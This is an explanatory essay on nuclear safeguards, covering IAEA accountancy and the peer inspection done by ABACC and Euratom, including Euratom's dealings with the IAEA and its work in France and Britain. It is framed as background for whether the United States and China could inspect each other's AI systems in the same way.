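# Regional nuclear inspection by ABACC and Euratom, and whether AI powers could inspect each other the same way

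## Nuclear safeguards and who may carry them out

Nuclear safeguards are the accounting, measurement and inspection that officials use to check that no state turns civil nuclear material into weapons. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), a worldwide organisation of states based in Vienna, applies them in almost every country. Two regional bodies also carry out inspections. Euratom, the European Atomic Energy Community, covers the member states of the European Union. ABACC, the Brazilian-Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials, belongs jointly to the two countries, which set it up in 1991 after years of mutual suspicion.

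ABACC and Euratom both practise peer inspection, in which inspectors answer to states bound by the same rules as the state they inspect. If the United States and China agreed to limit their most powerful artificial intelligence (AI) systems, each would need a way to check the other. Whether they could inspect each other as Brazil and Argentina do depends on how nuclear inspection works and who trusts its findings.

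### Why inspectors count uranium and plutonium

A nuclear weapon needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium, and the civil industry has the means to make both. Natural uranium contains about 0.7 percent uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Most power reactors use uranium enriched to between 3 and 5 percent, while weapon designers want around 90 percent. The same centrifuges can produce either, and enriching uranium to reactor grade takes more than half of the work needed to reach weapon grade. Plutonium forms in the fuel of ordinary uranium reactors, and a reprocessing plant can extract it chemically from the spent fuel for use in new fuel or a bomb.

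A peaceful nuclear programme and a military one differ in where the material goes, so an inspector learns little from the existence of a plant, and safeguards track the material instead. *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972) is the template for the IAEA's agreements with individual states. Its stated objective is "the timely detection of diversion of significant quantities of nuclear material", together with deterrence through the risk of early detection.

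In safeguards, a significant quantity is roughly the smallest amount of nuclear material from which a state might be able to make a bomb. It is eight kilograms of plutonium, or highly enriched uranium containing 25 kilograms of uranium-235. Detection is timely if it comes before the state could turn the missing material into a weapon. Highly enriched uranium needs little further processing, so the IAEA aims to detect the loss of one significant quantity of it within one month, as it reminded Iran in a letter (IAEA, 2025).

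### How an inspection works

Safeguards begin with the state's own records. Under the 1972 template, each state must run a national system that measures its nuclear material and records what arrives, leaves and remains. The state divides its plants into material balance areas, where staff can measure all the material that enters or leaves. It gives the IAEA design information about each plant and regular reports on each area.

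Inspectors then check the plant against its records. According to NTI, an American organisation that follows nuclear treaties, ABACC's inspectors audit documents, count and identify items, measure material with instruments that leave it intact, apply and check seals and surveillance equipment, and take samples for laboratory analysis. IAEA inspectors do the same kinds of work. Inspectors rarely have time to measure everything, so they pick items at random. An operator who has emptied a few drums out of several hundred cannot know which ones they will pick.

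The comparison at the centre of all this is material accountancy, and its arithmetic is simple:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

The closing stock is what people find when they physically measure the material in the area. Suppose a plant starts the year with 300 kilograms of plutonium, receives 1,000 and ships 960. Its books should show 340 kilograms. If the measured stock is 337, three kilograms are unaccounted for. There may be an innocent explanation, because scales and instruments have errors and some material sticks in pipes. If the errors over the year could add up to five kilograms in either direction, the result is consistent with an honest plant, but also with one that has lost eight kilograms, which is a significant quantity.

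Accountancy alone can miss the loss of a bomb's worth of material at a large plant, and the 1972 template adds containment and surveillance as "important complementary measures". A seal shows whether anyone has opened a storage vault since the last visit, and if nobody has, inspectors need not measure the contents again. Cameras cover the periods when no inspector is present. Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026) reports that in 2025 the IAEA carried out nearly 3,000 field verifications in 191 states, maintained nearly 1,400 cameras and verified more than 24,000 seals.

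Verification ends with a statement, for each material balance area, of how much material is unaccounted for over a given period and how accurate that figure is. The IAEA's Board of Governors, a committee of member states, may report a state if it finds that the agency is "not able to verify" that no diversion has taken place, in the last resort to the United Nations Security Council. It does not need proof that the state has diverted anything. The inspected state is therefore partly responsible for keeping itself verifiable.

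### Two classes of state

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 (NPT) determines which states must accept these safeguards. According to the IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* (2022), the treaty defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that had manufactured and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. The five members that meet this definition are China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. No state that first exploded a device on or after that date can qualify. The five promise not to hand over nuclear weapons or help others to acquire them, and every member promises to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. All the other members promise not to acquire nuclear weapons and must accept IAEA safeguards to verify that promise.

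The five have no such duty. Each has volunteered some of its civil facilities for limited safeguards, as a gesture to states that complained of unequal treatment. The United States and China, the two AI powers at issue here, have therefore never been under the full system.

The usual instrument for all other states is a comprehensive safeguards agreement. It covers all nuclear material in all peaceful activities on the state's territory, or under its control anywhere. Mining and ore processing are excluded. A state may withdraw material from safeguards for a military use that the treaty does not forbid, such as submarine propulsion, if it first makes an arrangement with the IAEA.

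Governments that accepted safeguards also wanted protection from the inspectors, and they got a good deal of it. The IAEA may ask only for the minimum information it needs. It must agree to examine especially sensitive design documents on the state's premises, without taking them away. If a state objects to a particular inspector, the agency has to propose another, and only repeated refusals go to the Board.

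A larger weakness was that in practice the IAEA could inspect only what a government had declared, even though the agreement legally covers all nuclear material in the country, as Kerr and Nikitin (2017) explain in *States' Obligations Under Additional Protocols to IAEA Comprehensive Safeguards Agreements*. After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors uncovered a large secret weapons programme in Iraq that the IAEA had almost entirely missed during its yearly visits to declared sites. Outside intelligence had done little better. Estimates before the war had put Iraq at least four or five years from having enough material for a bomb (Hirsch, 2004).

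The response, in 1997, was the Additional Protocol, an optional agreement that gives the IAEA more information and access to search for undeclared activities. A state that adopts it must also report fuel-cycle research that involves no nuclear material, its uranium mines, the use of each building near its declared facilities, the manufacture and export of sensitive equipment, and its nuclear plans for the next ten years. Inspectors may visit locations outside the declared sites on 24 hours' notice and carry out certain inspections at declared facilities on two hours' notice. They may also swab surfaces for laboratory tests that can detect traces of undeclared material.

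The added information is useful apart from the added access. *U.S.-IAEA Safeguards Agreement*, the American government's analysis of the protocol, points out that a wide declaration gives the agency something to compare with what it learns elsewhere, including from other states, which makes the early stages of a weapons programme much harder to hide. Under the protocol, a state that lies has to keep a whole industrial history consistent, rather than only falsify some numbers in its accounts.

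If a state has both agreements in force and the IAEA has found no sign of diversion or undeclared activity, the agency can reach what it calls the broader conclusion, that all the state's nuclear material remains in peaceful use. The European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026) reports that 75 states have that conclusion and another 63 with both agreements are still waiting for it. In 2024, the IAEA could draw no conclusion for 15 of the 190 states where it applied safeguards. Those 15 still had an old form of exemption for countries with little or no nuclear material.

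### Four possible inspectors

The rules leave open who should do the checking. There are four candidates, and each has something that the others lack.

The state is the cheapest inspector and the best informed. Its staff know the pipework and are on site every day, and the IAEA could not work without their measurements. The 1972 template requires the agency to make full use of the national system and to avoid duplicating its work. But a state that inspects itself has a conflict of interest. If its government decides to build a bomb, it controls the people who keep the records and can leave a site off its list of declared sites, as Iraq did.

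In direct mutual inspection, each state sends its own officials into the other's plants. Nobody has a stronger motive to inspect thoroughly, since a rival would be among the first to suffer from cheating. But an official who checks a centrifuge hall for diverted uranium may also learn how the centrifuges work, and he reports to a government that would like to know. The host will therefore try to limit what he sees, and if it limits the visit too much, the inspection can no longer show whether the host is complying. Either government can also expel the other's inspectors, and it is most likely to do so in a crisis, when both most need reassurance.

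A joint inspectorate, such as ABACC or Euratom, is a body that the inspected states own together and that inspects in its own name. Its inspectors can come from the industries they inspect, so they understand the plants, and the owners' secrets stay within a small circle. A permanent body with its own staff and procedures is also harder to suspend in anger than an exchange of visits. According to NTI, ABACC's governing commission has two members from each country, and the two governments lend ABACC its inspectors. This gives each side a full view of the other, but nobody on the commission represents a third country. Two owners who each have something to hide could tolerate each other's secret. More plausibly, two friendly governments might prefer not to embarrass each other over a discrepancy. If they fall out, the commission can split two against two and be unable to make decisions.

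External inspection means inspection by a body that the inspected states do not control, in practice the IAEA. The agency has no stake in the relations between two neighbours, and its standards are the same, at least on paper, for dozens of countries. However, its knowledge of a given plant is limited, because its inspectors visit only from time to time, under rules that keep their information to a minimum. They also depend on the host to let them in. The United States and Israel struck Iranian sites in June 2025 and again between February and April 2026. According to an IAEA report quoted by the Institute for Science and International Security (2026), the agency "stopped conducting verification activities in Iran" after 28 February. It had already been unable to draw a conclusion for 2025 about material at several Iranian facilities, which the European Union attributed to Iran's persistent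 lack of cooperation. The inspectors could not do their work even though Iran remained legally bound to accept safeguards throughout.

### The partner and everyone else

An inspection has two possible audiences. One is the partner, the neighbour or rival that would be in danger if the inspected state cheated. The other is the rest of the world, including other neighbours, countries that sell nuclear technology, and NPT members that have kept their own promises and want to see that others do. The same inspection may satisfy one audience but not the other.

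Confidentiality is a large part of the reason. The IAEA may not share what it learns in one state with any other state, except for specific information that it may give to its Board, and it can publish even summaries only if the states concerned agree. If Brazil and Argentina had only the IAEA, Argentina would learn each year that the agency had found no diversion in Brazil, but it would not see the measurements or help choose what to measure. That may not be enough for a government that deeply distrusts its neighbour. With a joint inspectorate, Argentina's experts take part in the work and its representatives sit on the body that receives the findings.

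Unlike Argentina and Brazil, an outside country has no experts in ABACC, so it has to judge whether two governments that now trade and cooperate would report each other. While the two partners fear each other, each has a strong reason to report the other, which gives outsiders a reason to trust the inspections. As peer inspection succeeds and that fear fades, the partners need the inspections less, and outsiders have less reason to trust them. An external inspector does not have this problem because its credibility never depended on the partners' rivalry.

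Under current law, peer inspection supplements external inspection. Hiroshima for Peace's *Hiroshima Report 2024* (2024) describes the Euratom and ABACC inspections as an addition to IAEA safeguards, and the IAEA's *Agreement Reached on Integrated Safeguards in European Union* (2010) traces safeguards in the Union to the Euratom Treaty and to three-way agreements between Euratom, its members and the IAEA. ABACC and the IAEA also work under a common agreement, and are supposed to reach independent conclusions while avoiding unnecessary duplication.

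When the IAEA accepts a measurement from a regional body, it saves money and spares the plant an interruption, but its own finding becomes a little less independent. Europe and South America have had to work out in practice with the agency how much it can rely on such measurements before outsiders stop trusting the result. An agreement on AI between the United States and China would start under different conditions, since there is no worldwide AI inspectorate for their officials to work beside.

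## How Euratom and the IAEA came to inspect the same plants

Euratom had inspectors in European plants long before the IAEA had a general right to enter them. Belgium, France, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and West Germany signed the Euratom Treaty in 1957. Euratom set up its inspectorate in May 1960, and by the end of that year its inspectors had worked in every member state with a nuclear installation. The IAEA's agreement with these countries, except France, dates from 1973 and took effect in 1977. The IAEA therefore had to fit its inspections around those of Euratom, which already had its own laws and staff.

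### Powers over companies

The treaty makes Euratom's Commission responsible for safeguards. In 1967 that Commission merged into what is now the European Commission, which still has its powers. Under the current text, the *Consolidated version of the Treaty establishing the European Atomic Energy Community* (2016), anyone who runs a plant that produces, separates or uses nuclear material must declare the plant's basic technical characteristics to the Commission and keep records from which the Commission can account for the material. A company that reprocesses spent fuel also needs the Commission's approval for its chemical techniques. Companies deal with the Commission directly and only have to notify their own government of what they have sent.

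The Commission recruits its own inspectors and consults a member state only before an inspector's first assignment there. Inspectors have access "at all times" to all the places, data and people they need to see. The government may send officials along, provided they do not slow the inspectors down.

If someone refuses the inspectors entry, the Commission applies for an order to the President of the Court of Justice, the Community's highest court, who must decide within three days. In an urgent case, the Commission can issue the order itself and seek the President's approval afterwards. The national authorities must then ensure that the inspectors get in. No judge can order a plant to admit IAEA inspectors.

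The Commission can also punish companies. In order of severity, it can issue a warning, withdraw financial or technical help, put the company under an outside administrator for up to four months, or take away some or all of its nuclear material. The Commission and the national government choose the administrator together. The Commission has weaker powers against governments. It can set a deadline for ending an infringement and go to the Court if the government misses it. A judgment would hardly stop a government that had decided to build a bomb, but the proceedings would alert its neighbours.

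Two provisions of the Euratom Treaty limit what Euratom's inspections can prove. The Commission must satisfy itself that nobody diverts materials "from their intended uses as declared by the users", so it compares actual use with declared use. The IAEA checks that material has not gone into weapons, whatever the operator declared. The treaty also exempts material intended for defence once special processing for that purpose has begun. A member state could therefore make nuclear weapons without breaking the treaty, as France did.

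### Why six governments agreed

The war had ended only twelve years earlier, and four of the six members had been under German occupation. Their public reasons were economic. In the treaty's preamble, reproduced in the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Treaty establishing the European Atomic Energy Community* (1996), the heads of state describe nuclear energy as essential to industry and declare that only a prompt joint effort could succeed. Members gained a common market in specialised materials and equipment, with free movement of capital and nuclear specialists. The consolidated treaty also gives the Community formal ownership of special fissile material, meaning plutonium and enriched uranium. As part of this bargain, companies that wanted the fuel had to accept safeguards inspections.

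The part that fear of Germany played in Euratom's founding has to be inferred from the treaty's terms, because the signatories were unlikely to write that they distrusted one of their own members. West Germany had promised its allies in 1954 that it would not make nuclear weapons on its territory, and its neighbours had good reason to want someone to check. Euratom's six founding members had already placed their coal and steel industries under a common authority in 1951, and Euratom took a similar approach to the nuclear industry. The same officials inspected Dutch, French and German plants under the same rules, so West Germany could accept supervision without being singled out as a former enemy.

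France was content for a different reason, which was that the exemption for defence material left it free to pursue the bomb. It first tested one in 1960. The system was acceptable because it treated companies equally, even though the two biggest members had very different military plans. That difference became awkward when the rest of the world began to negotiate a treaty that divided states by whether they had the bomb.

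### The self-inspection charge

By the mid-1960s, when negotiations on the NPT began, Euratom's members trusted its inspections, but outsiders were harder to convince. The Soviet Union, which worried above all about a West German bomb, objected that Euratom amounted to self-inspection, because officials of a Western European body would certify that Western European states were keeping their promises. All six members belonged to NATO, the Western military alliance, so if one of them cheated, the others might prefer to deal with it privately. Accepting Euratom's inspections could also set a precedent for any group of friendly states to set up an inspectorate and ask for the same treatment.

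The Euratom members did not want to replace a working system, or to pay for a second set of inspectors who would learn their companies' secrets. They also wanted to protect the common market. Under the NPT, the IAEA would have the right to inspect plants in West Germany and its non-nuclear neighbours but not in France, which would divide a market meant to have no internal boundaries. The Belgian government assured its Chamber of Representatives that it had taken care to keep the NPT from hindering European integration, and that the aims of the two treaties were compatible.

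As a compromise, the NPT's negotiators allowed a member without nuclear weapons to conclude its agreement with the IAEA "either individually or together with other States". The Euratom countries could negotiate as a group, with Euratom taking part, but they could not keep the IAEA out. They used ratification as their remaining leverage. Fischer recalls in *IAEA/EURATOM Agreement*, the agency's own explanation of the deal, that Belgium, West Germany, Italy, Luxembourg and the Netherlands signed the NPT in 1969 but indicated that they would ratify it only after reaching a satisfactory agreement with the IAEA.

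The West German government answered the charge of self-inspection, at least indirectly, in a memorandum sent to parliament with the finished agreement and included in the Deutscher Bundestag's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zu dem Übereinkommen vom 5. April 1973* (1973). The government argued that Euratom's system could claim much greater credibility than a national one because it was multinational. This is a good answer to the suspicion that Germans were inspecting Germans, because a German operator who wanted to hide plutonium would have had to deceive or recruit officials of several nationalities who reported to Brussels and Luxembourg.

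It is a weaker answer to the suspicion that allies would cover for each other. Whether they would depends on what the Commission and the other members do after their inspectors find something, and the members' shared interests matter more there than the number of nationalities. The memorandum does not address this.

### The agreement of 1973

Talks with the IAEA began in November 1971 and produced a text in July 1972, after seven rounds. The parties signed it in Brussels on 5 April 1973. Denmark and Ireland, which had just joined the Community, also signed and gave up their existing separate agreements with the agency. According to Fischer, the agreement would bring more than half of the nuclear power plants in states without nuclear weapons under NPT safeguards.

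The IAEA's *The Text of the Agreement between Belgium, Denmark* (1973) is usually known by its document number, INFCIRC/193. It follows the IAEA's standard template, with an added protocol on how the two inspectorates work together. In Article 3, the central provision, Euratom undertakes to apply its own safeguards in cooperation with the agency to ascertain that nobody diverts material to nuclear weapons. This is a stricter aim than the "declared use" standard in Euratom's own treaty. The IAEA undertakes to apply its safeguards so that it can verify the findings of Euratom's system. Its verification must include "independent measurements and observations", and it must take "due account of the effectiveness" of that system. Article 4 requires all parties to avoid unnecessary duplication.

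The IAEA must reach its own conclusion about these states, because the agreement requires independent measurements and the Board can still report any state that the agency is unable to verify. "Due account" affects how much work the agency has to do to reach that conclusion. A government that wanted few IAEA inspectors could instead read the phrase as an instruction to rely on Euratom, and the West German memorandum leans towards this reading. It presents the two organisations as equals, notes that the inspection effort for both is well below the ceilings in the agency's template, and adds that the IAEA's share is only a part of Euratom's.

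Fischer explains that the template lets the IAEA reduce its inspection effort where the people who check the accounts are independent of the people who run the plant. Euratom's inspectors do not belong to the operator or to its government, so the IAEA reduces its effort more than it would for a national office. The agreed figures for inspection effort apply only as long as Euratom meets a list of specific commitments.

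Operators send their reports to Euratom, which checks and analyses them and passes them to the IAEA every month. The two bodies examine plant designs together. Euratom tells the IAEA its inspection plans in advance, and the IAEA carries out its routine inspections at the same time as some of Euratom's. The IAEA limits itself to observing Euratom's inspectors where that is enough for its purposes. It can also carry out special inspections of its own if it gives reasons. A confidential document for each plant sets out the procedures and the number of inspection days allotted to each body.

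In plants that handle nuclear material in bulk, as powder, liquid or gas, the IAEA relies on sampling. The operator takes samples from the flow of material, Euratom requires some of these so that it can check the operator's figures, and the IAEA takes duplicates of a proportion of Euratom's samples. Fischer describes the result as a thin layer of sampling on top of a fatter one. This method works only if the IAEA can verify both the operator's measurements and Euratom's, and if all the samples are taken at random.

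Suppose that Euratom has results for 300 samples, 30 of them false, and the IAEA checks 30 of the 300 at random. It has less than a 4 percent chance of missing every false result. If only three of the 300 are false, that chance rises to about 73 percent. The IAEA can therefore expect to notice if Euratom's results are widely unreliable. But a small fraud at a single plant, carried out with Euratom's help, would have a good chance of going unnoticed, and the outside world depends on Euratom's honesty to protect against that. The IAEA also has other checks, such as seals and cameras, so a cheat's real odds would be worse than these.

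### Two inspectors for one job

The two inspectorates worked together in one of two ways, depending on the type of plant. Under the "observation regime", Euratom's inspectors did the work while IAEA inspectors watched. In "joint teams", inspectors from both organisations did it together. Neither arrangement saved much labour, because observers had to stay as long as the inspectors they watched, and each organisation had its own legal duty to reach a conclusion, so it was reluctant to drop a task just because the other was doing it.

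The waste was greatest at fuel fabrication plants, which accounted for 60 percent of the inspection effort under the agreement, according to Thorstensen and Chitumbo in *Safeguards in the European Union*. Both worked in the IAEA division that dealt with these inspections. One uranium fuel plant took up 450 person-days of IAEA inspection a year. A person-day is a day on which one inspector has access to a plant for up to eight hours, so this is more than one inspector every day of the year. In 1990 the IAEA took more than 300 samples for analysis in Euratom countries, and Euratom presumably took at least as many. The two bodies analysed their samples in separate laboratories, although about half the total would have been enough. They were also developing different video surveillance systems.

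A working group set up in September 1991 reviewed all this and recommended abandoning both arrangements. On 28 April 1992, Hans Blix, the head of the IAEA, and António Cardoso e Cunha, the European commissioner responsible for Euratom, signed the New Partnership Approach. Its best-known rule is "one job, one person". If a container has to be weighed, one inspector from either body weighs it and both use the result. Quality-control measures allow each body to still be confident in its own conclusion. The two also agreed to share laboratories, to cooperate on research and training, and to use instruments in place of inspectors where they could.

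At an ordinary power reactor without plutonium fuel, for example, inspectors verify all the nuclear material once a year and make three shorter visits at quarterly intervals in between, with extra visits when spent fuel leaves the site. One inspector from either organisation can carry out a shorter visit. Euratom's inspector may install or remove the sealed cameras on the IAEA's behalf. To guard against substitution, the cameras carry devices that record where they were installed and removed, and staff of both organisations review the recordings together in Luxembourg.

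The effect on the IAEA's workload was large. Thorstensen and Chitumbo give figures for three fuel plants and for all the countries under the agreement combined. Two of these plants made mixed-oxide fuel, a blend of uranium and plutonium oxides. This fuel needs close supervision because its plutonium has already been separated from spent fuel.

| IAEA inspection effort, person-days a year | Before the 1992 agreement | After |
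|---|---|---|
| Mixed-oxide fuel plant, not fully operating by 1995 | about 650 | 330 |
| Second mixed-oxide fuel plant | about 410 | 290 in 1993, with 150 foreseen |
| Low-enriched uranium fuel plant in Germany | 450 | 65 |
| All plants in the countries concerned | about 3,000 | about 1,200 |

The total of 1,800 person-days saved overstates what the new rules achieved, because two large facilities closed during the same period. The three plants in the table account for about 825 of those days, and one of them was running below capacity. Still, inspection at the German uranium plant fell from 450 person-days to 65, which is hard to explain without a change in method. The IAEA moved some of the inspectors it no longer needed in Western Europe to the newly independent states of the former Soviet Union.

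The figures do not show whether the IAEA would still have caught a cheat. Person-days measure inspection effort, and the IAEA's own officials were judging a reform that their organisation had negotiated. Blix warned the Board in June 1992 that member states would accept a genuine partnership but not the delegation of the agency's tasks to Euratom, and that the IAEA must have access to all necessary information. On paper the partnership meets these conditions, since the agency still plans the work to its own criteria and draws its own conclusions. But where an IAEA official once stood beside the Euratom inspector, the agency now often relies on that inspector's result and a tamper-proof camera, so outside governments have to trust Euratom somewhat more than before 1992.

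### A lost cargo and a forgotten pallet

Euratom's record contains one serious loss, from before the IAEA joined the system. On 17 November 1968, the freighter Scheersberg A left Antwerp for Genoa with 560 drums of yellowcake, a crude concentrate of natural uranium. It docked in Turkey on 2 December without them. Time's *Uranium* put the cargo at 200 tons and traced it to Israel through a transfer to another ship in the eastern Mediterranean. Davenport's *The secrets of Israel's Bomb coup* also traced it to the Israeli secret service, and noted that Israel denied responsibility.

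Euratom's accounting did pick up the loss. In a routine check two months after the ship sailed, the inspectorate asked the Italian paint company due to receive the uranium whether it had arrived. When the company said no, Euratom opened an inquiry into what it called the Plumbat affair. But its powers covered only companies and plants inside the Community, and it had no police, so after a few months it had to ask Western security services for help. A West German investigation stopped soon after it began, for reasons that Time could not discover.

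Yellowcake is far from being bomb material, so American officials were not alarmed. But natural uranium can fuel a reactor that makes plutonium. The IAEA now counts ten tonnes of natural uranium as a significant quantity, and the ship was carrying well over ten times that amount, without allowing for impurities.

The secrecy mattered more to outsiders than the theft. According to Davenport, the European Commission concealed the loss for nine years out of embarrassment. Some governments knew, since Euratom had asked their security services for help and American officials had seen its report. Everyone else went on assuming that none of Euratom's uranium was missing. Soviet negotiators had predicted that allies would be discreet in this way, and the affair took place a few months after the NPT opened for signature.

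Whether the IAEA's arrival closed the gap is less clear than British ministers claimed. In UK Parliament's *HL Deb 10 July 1978 vol 394 cc1300-1* (1978), the record of a House of Lords exchange, the Foreign Office minister Lord Goronwy-Roberts pointed out that the Euratom states had not accepted IAEA safeguards in 1968. With both bodies at work, he said, a repetition would be "impossible to keep quiet". He may have been right about the publicity, but the 1973 agreement adds less to detection. Its rules are lighter for uranium that has not yet entered the fuel cycle, and the IAEA waived special inspections of shipments within the Community. According to its papers, the Scheersberg A was making such a shipment, from Belgium to Italy. Euratom would still have been the first to notice, probably by asking the buyer.

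Transnuklear, a West German company that moved nuclear waste, had paid bribes and sent mislabelled drums back from the Belgian nuclear centre at Mol, and some feared that weapons material had also gone missing. In 1988 a British minister told Parliament that a joint inspection by Euratom and the IAEA had found no evidence of any failure of Euratom safeguards. Many outsiders were unconvinced. Science for Peace's *A Nuclear Watergate* reported that many experts regarded European plants that handle material in bulk as a weak and relatively unknown part of the safeguards system. The IAEA's participation gives the inspection's finding some credibility, but the inspectors were also assessing their own earlier work.

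Euratom went a long time without using its power to impose sanctions. The European Commission's decisions 001 and 002 on sanctions date from 1990 and 1992, which suggests that it had taken no formal decision of this kind in the previous thirty years. The first concerned a fuel plant in Lingen, West Germany, owned by Advanced Nuclear Fuels. The European Commission's *Commission Decision of 1 August 1990* (1990) describes the incident. On 8 May 1990, workers mistakenly left a pallet outdoors, next to the store for empty containers. It still held three boxes with about 147 kilograms of low-enriched uranium. Three days later, an employee who was loading 72 empty containers for the company's American parent assumed that the pallet was empty too. He replaced its radioactivity labels with ones marked "empty" and put it on the lorry, and the uranium was flown to Seattle as ordinary freight.

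Staff at the American plant found the uranium on 15 May during a routine radiation check, and the German company told Euratom the next day. The error was unintentional, the seals were intact, and the boxes held only about five kilograms of uranium-235. The Commission still considered a warning too mild and put the company under administration for four months, for safeguards matters only. The administrators could see every document and give instructions to any member of staff.

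The company appealed in October, which automatically suspended the sanction. In December the Court of Justice's *Order of the Court* (1990) made the sanction enforceable immediately, two weeks before it was due to expire. The judges observed that Advanced Nuclear Fuels had not noticed that its uranium was gone until outsiders told it. The Commission could make a careless company reorganise its procedures, with the host government's agreement, which is much more than the IAEA can do. But Euratom had not noticed the loss either, and the error came to light because an American technician had a radiation meter.

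The inspectors did better in the second case, at a plant in Dounreay, Scotland, that recovered uranium from scrap. According to the European Commission's *Commission Decision of 4 March 1992* (1992), they complained of unrecorded transfers after a stocktaking in March 1991 and found more that summer, after the operator had modified the plant. In November the operator's own stocktaking showed an unacceptably large amount of uranium unaccounted for, and the operator shut the plant down. A second stocktaking, after a complete washout, brought the figure close to zero. The Commission concluded that the operator had kept poor records but had not lost material, and it issued a warning. Material accountancy worked much as intended, although the shutdown came eight months after the first complaint.

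Both sanctioned companies had been careless and did not contest the facts. Neither case showed how Euratom would respond if a member government were behind a fraud. The Commission could still go to the Court then, but the IAEA's right to report to the Security Council would matter more to everyone outside the Union.

### Inspection today

Euratom now monitors around 700 installations and more than 1,500 holders of small quantities of nuclear material. In 2016 it had more than 130 inspectors, all permanent EU officials with security clearance. They carried out 1,167 on-site inspections that year, almost a tenth of them unannounced. Around 60 percent of Euratom's inspections at that time were joint inspections with the IAEA, and the two share the cost of equipment. The rest include inspections in the countries with nuclear weapons, where the IAEA has much less to do.

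The Commission has also replaced its 2005 regulation on what operators must report with Regulation 2025/974, which was due to enter into force on 6 July 2025 (European Commission, 2025). A 2022 evaluation judged the old rules a success but found that they had gradually become less effective as technology and the industry changed. Under the new rules, users with small amounts of material have less to report, and more of the reporting is electronic. The rules also take account of the Union's nuclear cooperation agreements with other countries. The 1957 treaty requires Euratom to enforce the conditions that those agreements place on supplied material.

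Operators of certain complex installations must now plan for safeguards at the design stage, when leaving room for a camera or a measuring station is still cheap. The regulation provides reporting templates for novel reactors and for the deep underground repositories where some member states intend to bury spent fuel. Material accountancy depends on inspectors being able to measure the stock again, which they cannot do once an operator has sealed a repository. The IAEA and Euratom will then both have to rely on the records and measurements they made before it closed.

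## Euratom inspectors in nuclear-armed France and Britain, and Britain's exit

The NPT does not oblige nuclear-weapon states such as France and Britain to accept IAEA inspectors. The Euratom Treaty does not distinguish between members with nuclear weapons and those without. Euratom's inspectors have worked in French civil plants since 1960, and they worked in British ones from 1973, when Britain joined the Community, until the end of 2020. In both countries they did many checks that the IAEA did not.

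### Civil plants and military material

The IAEA's rights in nuclear-armed states come from voluntary offer agreements, under which the state lists facilities and the agency chooses which of them to inspect. According to *BREXATOM* (Sudakovova 2019), a study of Britain's withdrawal from Euratom, the American and British lists included all civil facilities, while France listed only those with material that another country wanted under safeguards. Russia offered places where IAEA inspectors could gain experience, such as fast reactors. China opened a plant only when a supplier such as Australia asked it to.

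Euratom's safeguards in France cover all nuclear material in peaceful use. Anne-Friederike Mildenstein, a legal officer at the European Commission, traces the system to American export conditions in *Nuclear Law Bulletin No. 114* (2026), published by the Nuclear Energy Agency, a body of mostly Western governments. In the 1950s the United States was the world's largest supplier of nuclear material, and it required its exports to stay in civil use and remain traceable. Euratom now enforces suppliers' conditions under cooperation agreements with nine countries, including Australia, Canada and Kazakhstan. Although France has nuclear weapons, inspecting its reactors can assure Canada that Canadian uranium has not gone into a bomb.

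Britain had a different reason for its offer to the IAEA, which took effect in 1978. It wanted to show countries without nuclear weapons that inspections under the NPT would not put them at a commercial disadvantage.

Neither inspectorate could follow material into the military programme. Article 84 of the Euratom Treaty exempts defence material for any military use, not only weapons. The exemption starts when special processing begins, which the government decides, and still applies when the finished product goes to a military establishment. Britain's agreement with the IAEA also allowed it to withdraw material or remove a whole facility from the list for reasons of national security. By 2017, according to the UK government's *Euratom Exit Factsheet* (2017), withdrawals involved only small quantities for purposes such as calibrating instruments and radiation shielding.

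This boundary was hardest to check at Sellafield, the large reprocessing site in north-west England, which handled both civil and military material. In 1987 an MP asked whether Euratom inspectors could enter B205, a reprocessing plant there. The minister replied that they had continuing access to all civil material at Sellafield, according to Hansard (1987), the official record of Parliament, but he did not say whether they could enter the plant. Hansard also records that another MP, Llew Smith, later asked what Euratom had verified at what he called the "mixed civil military reprocessing plant". If civil and military batches pass through the same equipment, an inspector who may account only for the civil ones has to rely on the operator to say which batch a loss came from.

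### How much each inspectorate did

Most of the British figures below come from ministers' answers to Smith, who asked about inspections for years. The national figures are from Hansard (1997) and the Sellafield figures are from Hansard (2001).

| Inspection effort, person-days a year | Euratom | IAEA |
|---|---|---|
| All of Britain, 1989 | just under 2,000 | about 400 to 670 |
| All of Britain, 1996 | just over 3,000 | about 400 to 670 |
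| Sellafield, 1994 | 1,400 to 1,750 | about 290 |
| Sellafield, 2000 | 1,400 to 1,750 | about 190 |

In 1996 Euratom spent at least four times as many person-days in Britain as the IAEA. Its work at Sellafield alone took more than the roughly 1,200 person-days that the IAEA needed for all the Community's members without nuclear weapons after the 1992 reform. Euratom inspected every part of Sellafield that held civil material. The IAEA chose to inspect four parts, all stores for fuel or plutonium, and reduced its effort during the 1990s to concentrate on the main plutonium stores.

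Euratom's own effort later fell. In 2014 its inspectors made about 220 visits to Britain and spent about 1,000 person-days there, a third of the 1996 figure. They were at Sellafield about three weeks out of every four, visited enrichment plants monthly, and visited some small users only once in several years.

In France, Euratom and the IAEA differ most clearly in what they may inspect, since the IAEA is confined to specific civil installations. Euratom also put much of its technical effort there. In 2017 it analysed most of its fuel-cycle samples in two laboratories, at Sellafield and at La Hague, the French reprocessing site. *Centralized Monitoring Of Inspection Data In France* describes how IRSN, the state's radiation protection and nuclear safety institute, keeps statistics on Euratom's visits, tracks how operators answer the letters that follow, and helps them respond.

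The Commission also imposed sanctions in both countries. NEA's bulletin lists eight sanction decisions between 1990 and 2006, four against British operators and one against a French operator. All five were warnings, including the one to Dounreay. Euratom was evidently willing to reprimand companies in its nuclear-armed members, but it did not publish its warnings to Cadarache in France in 1994 and Harwell in England in 2005. Governments outside the Community could not tell from these warnings what had gone wrong or whether the operator had fixed it.

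### What Britain had to replace

The British referendum of June 2016 asked voters about the European Union and did not mention Euratom, which is legally separate. Prime Minister Theresa May gave notice of withdrawal from both on 29 March 2017. Sudakovova quotes Silke Goldberg, a specialist in European and nuclear law, who considered leaving Euratom a political choice that the law did not require, and attributed it to the government's reluctance to accept the jurisdiction of a non-British institution. Euratom relies on the Court of Justice to get its inspectors into plants, so on Goldberg's reading Britain left partly because it objected to the jurisdiction that makes those inspections hardest to refuse.

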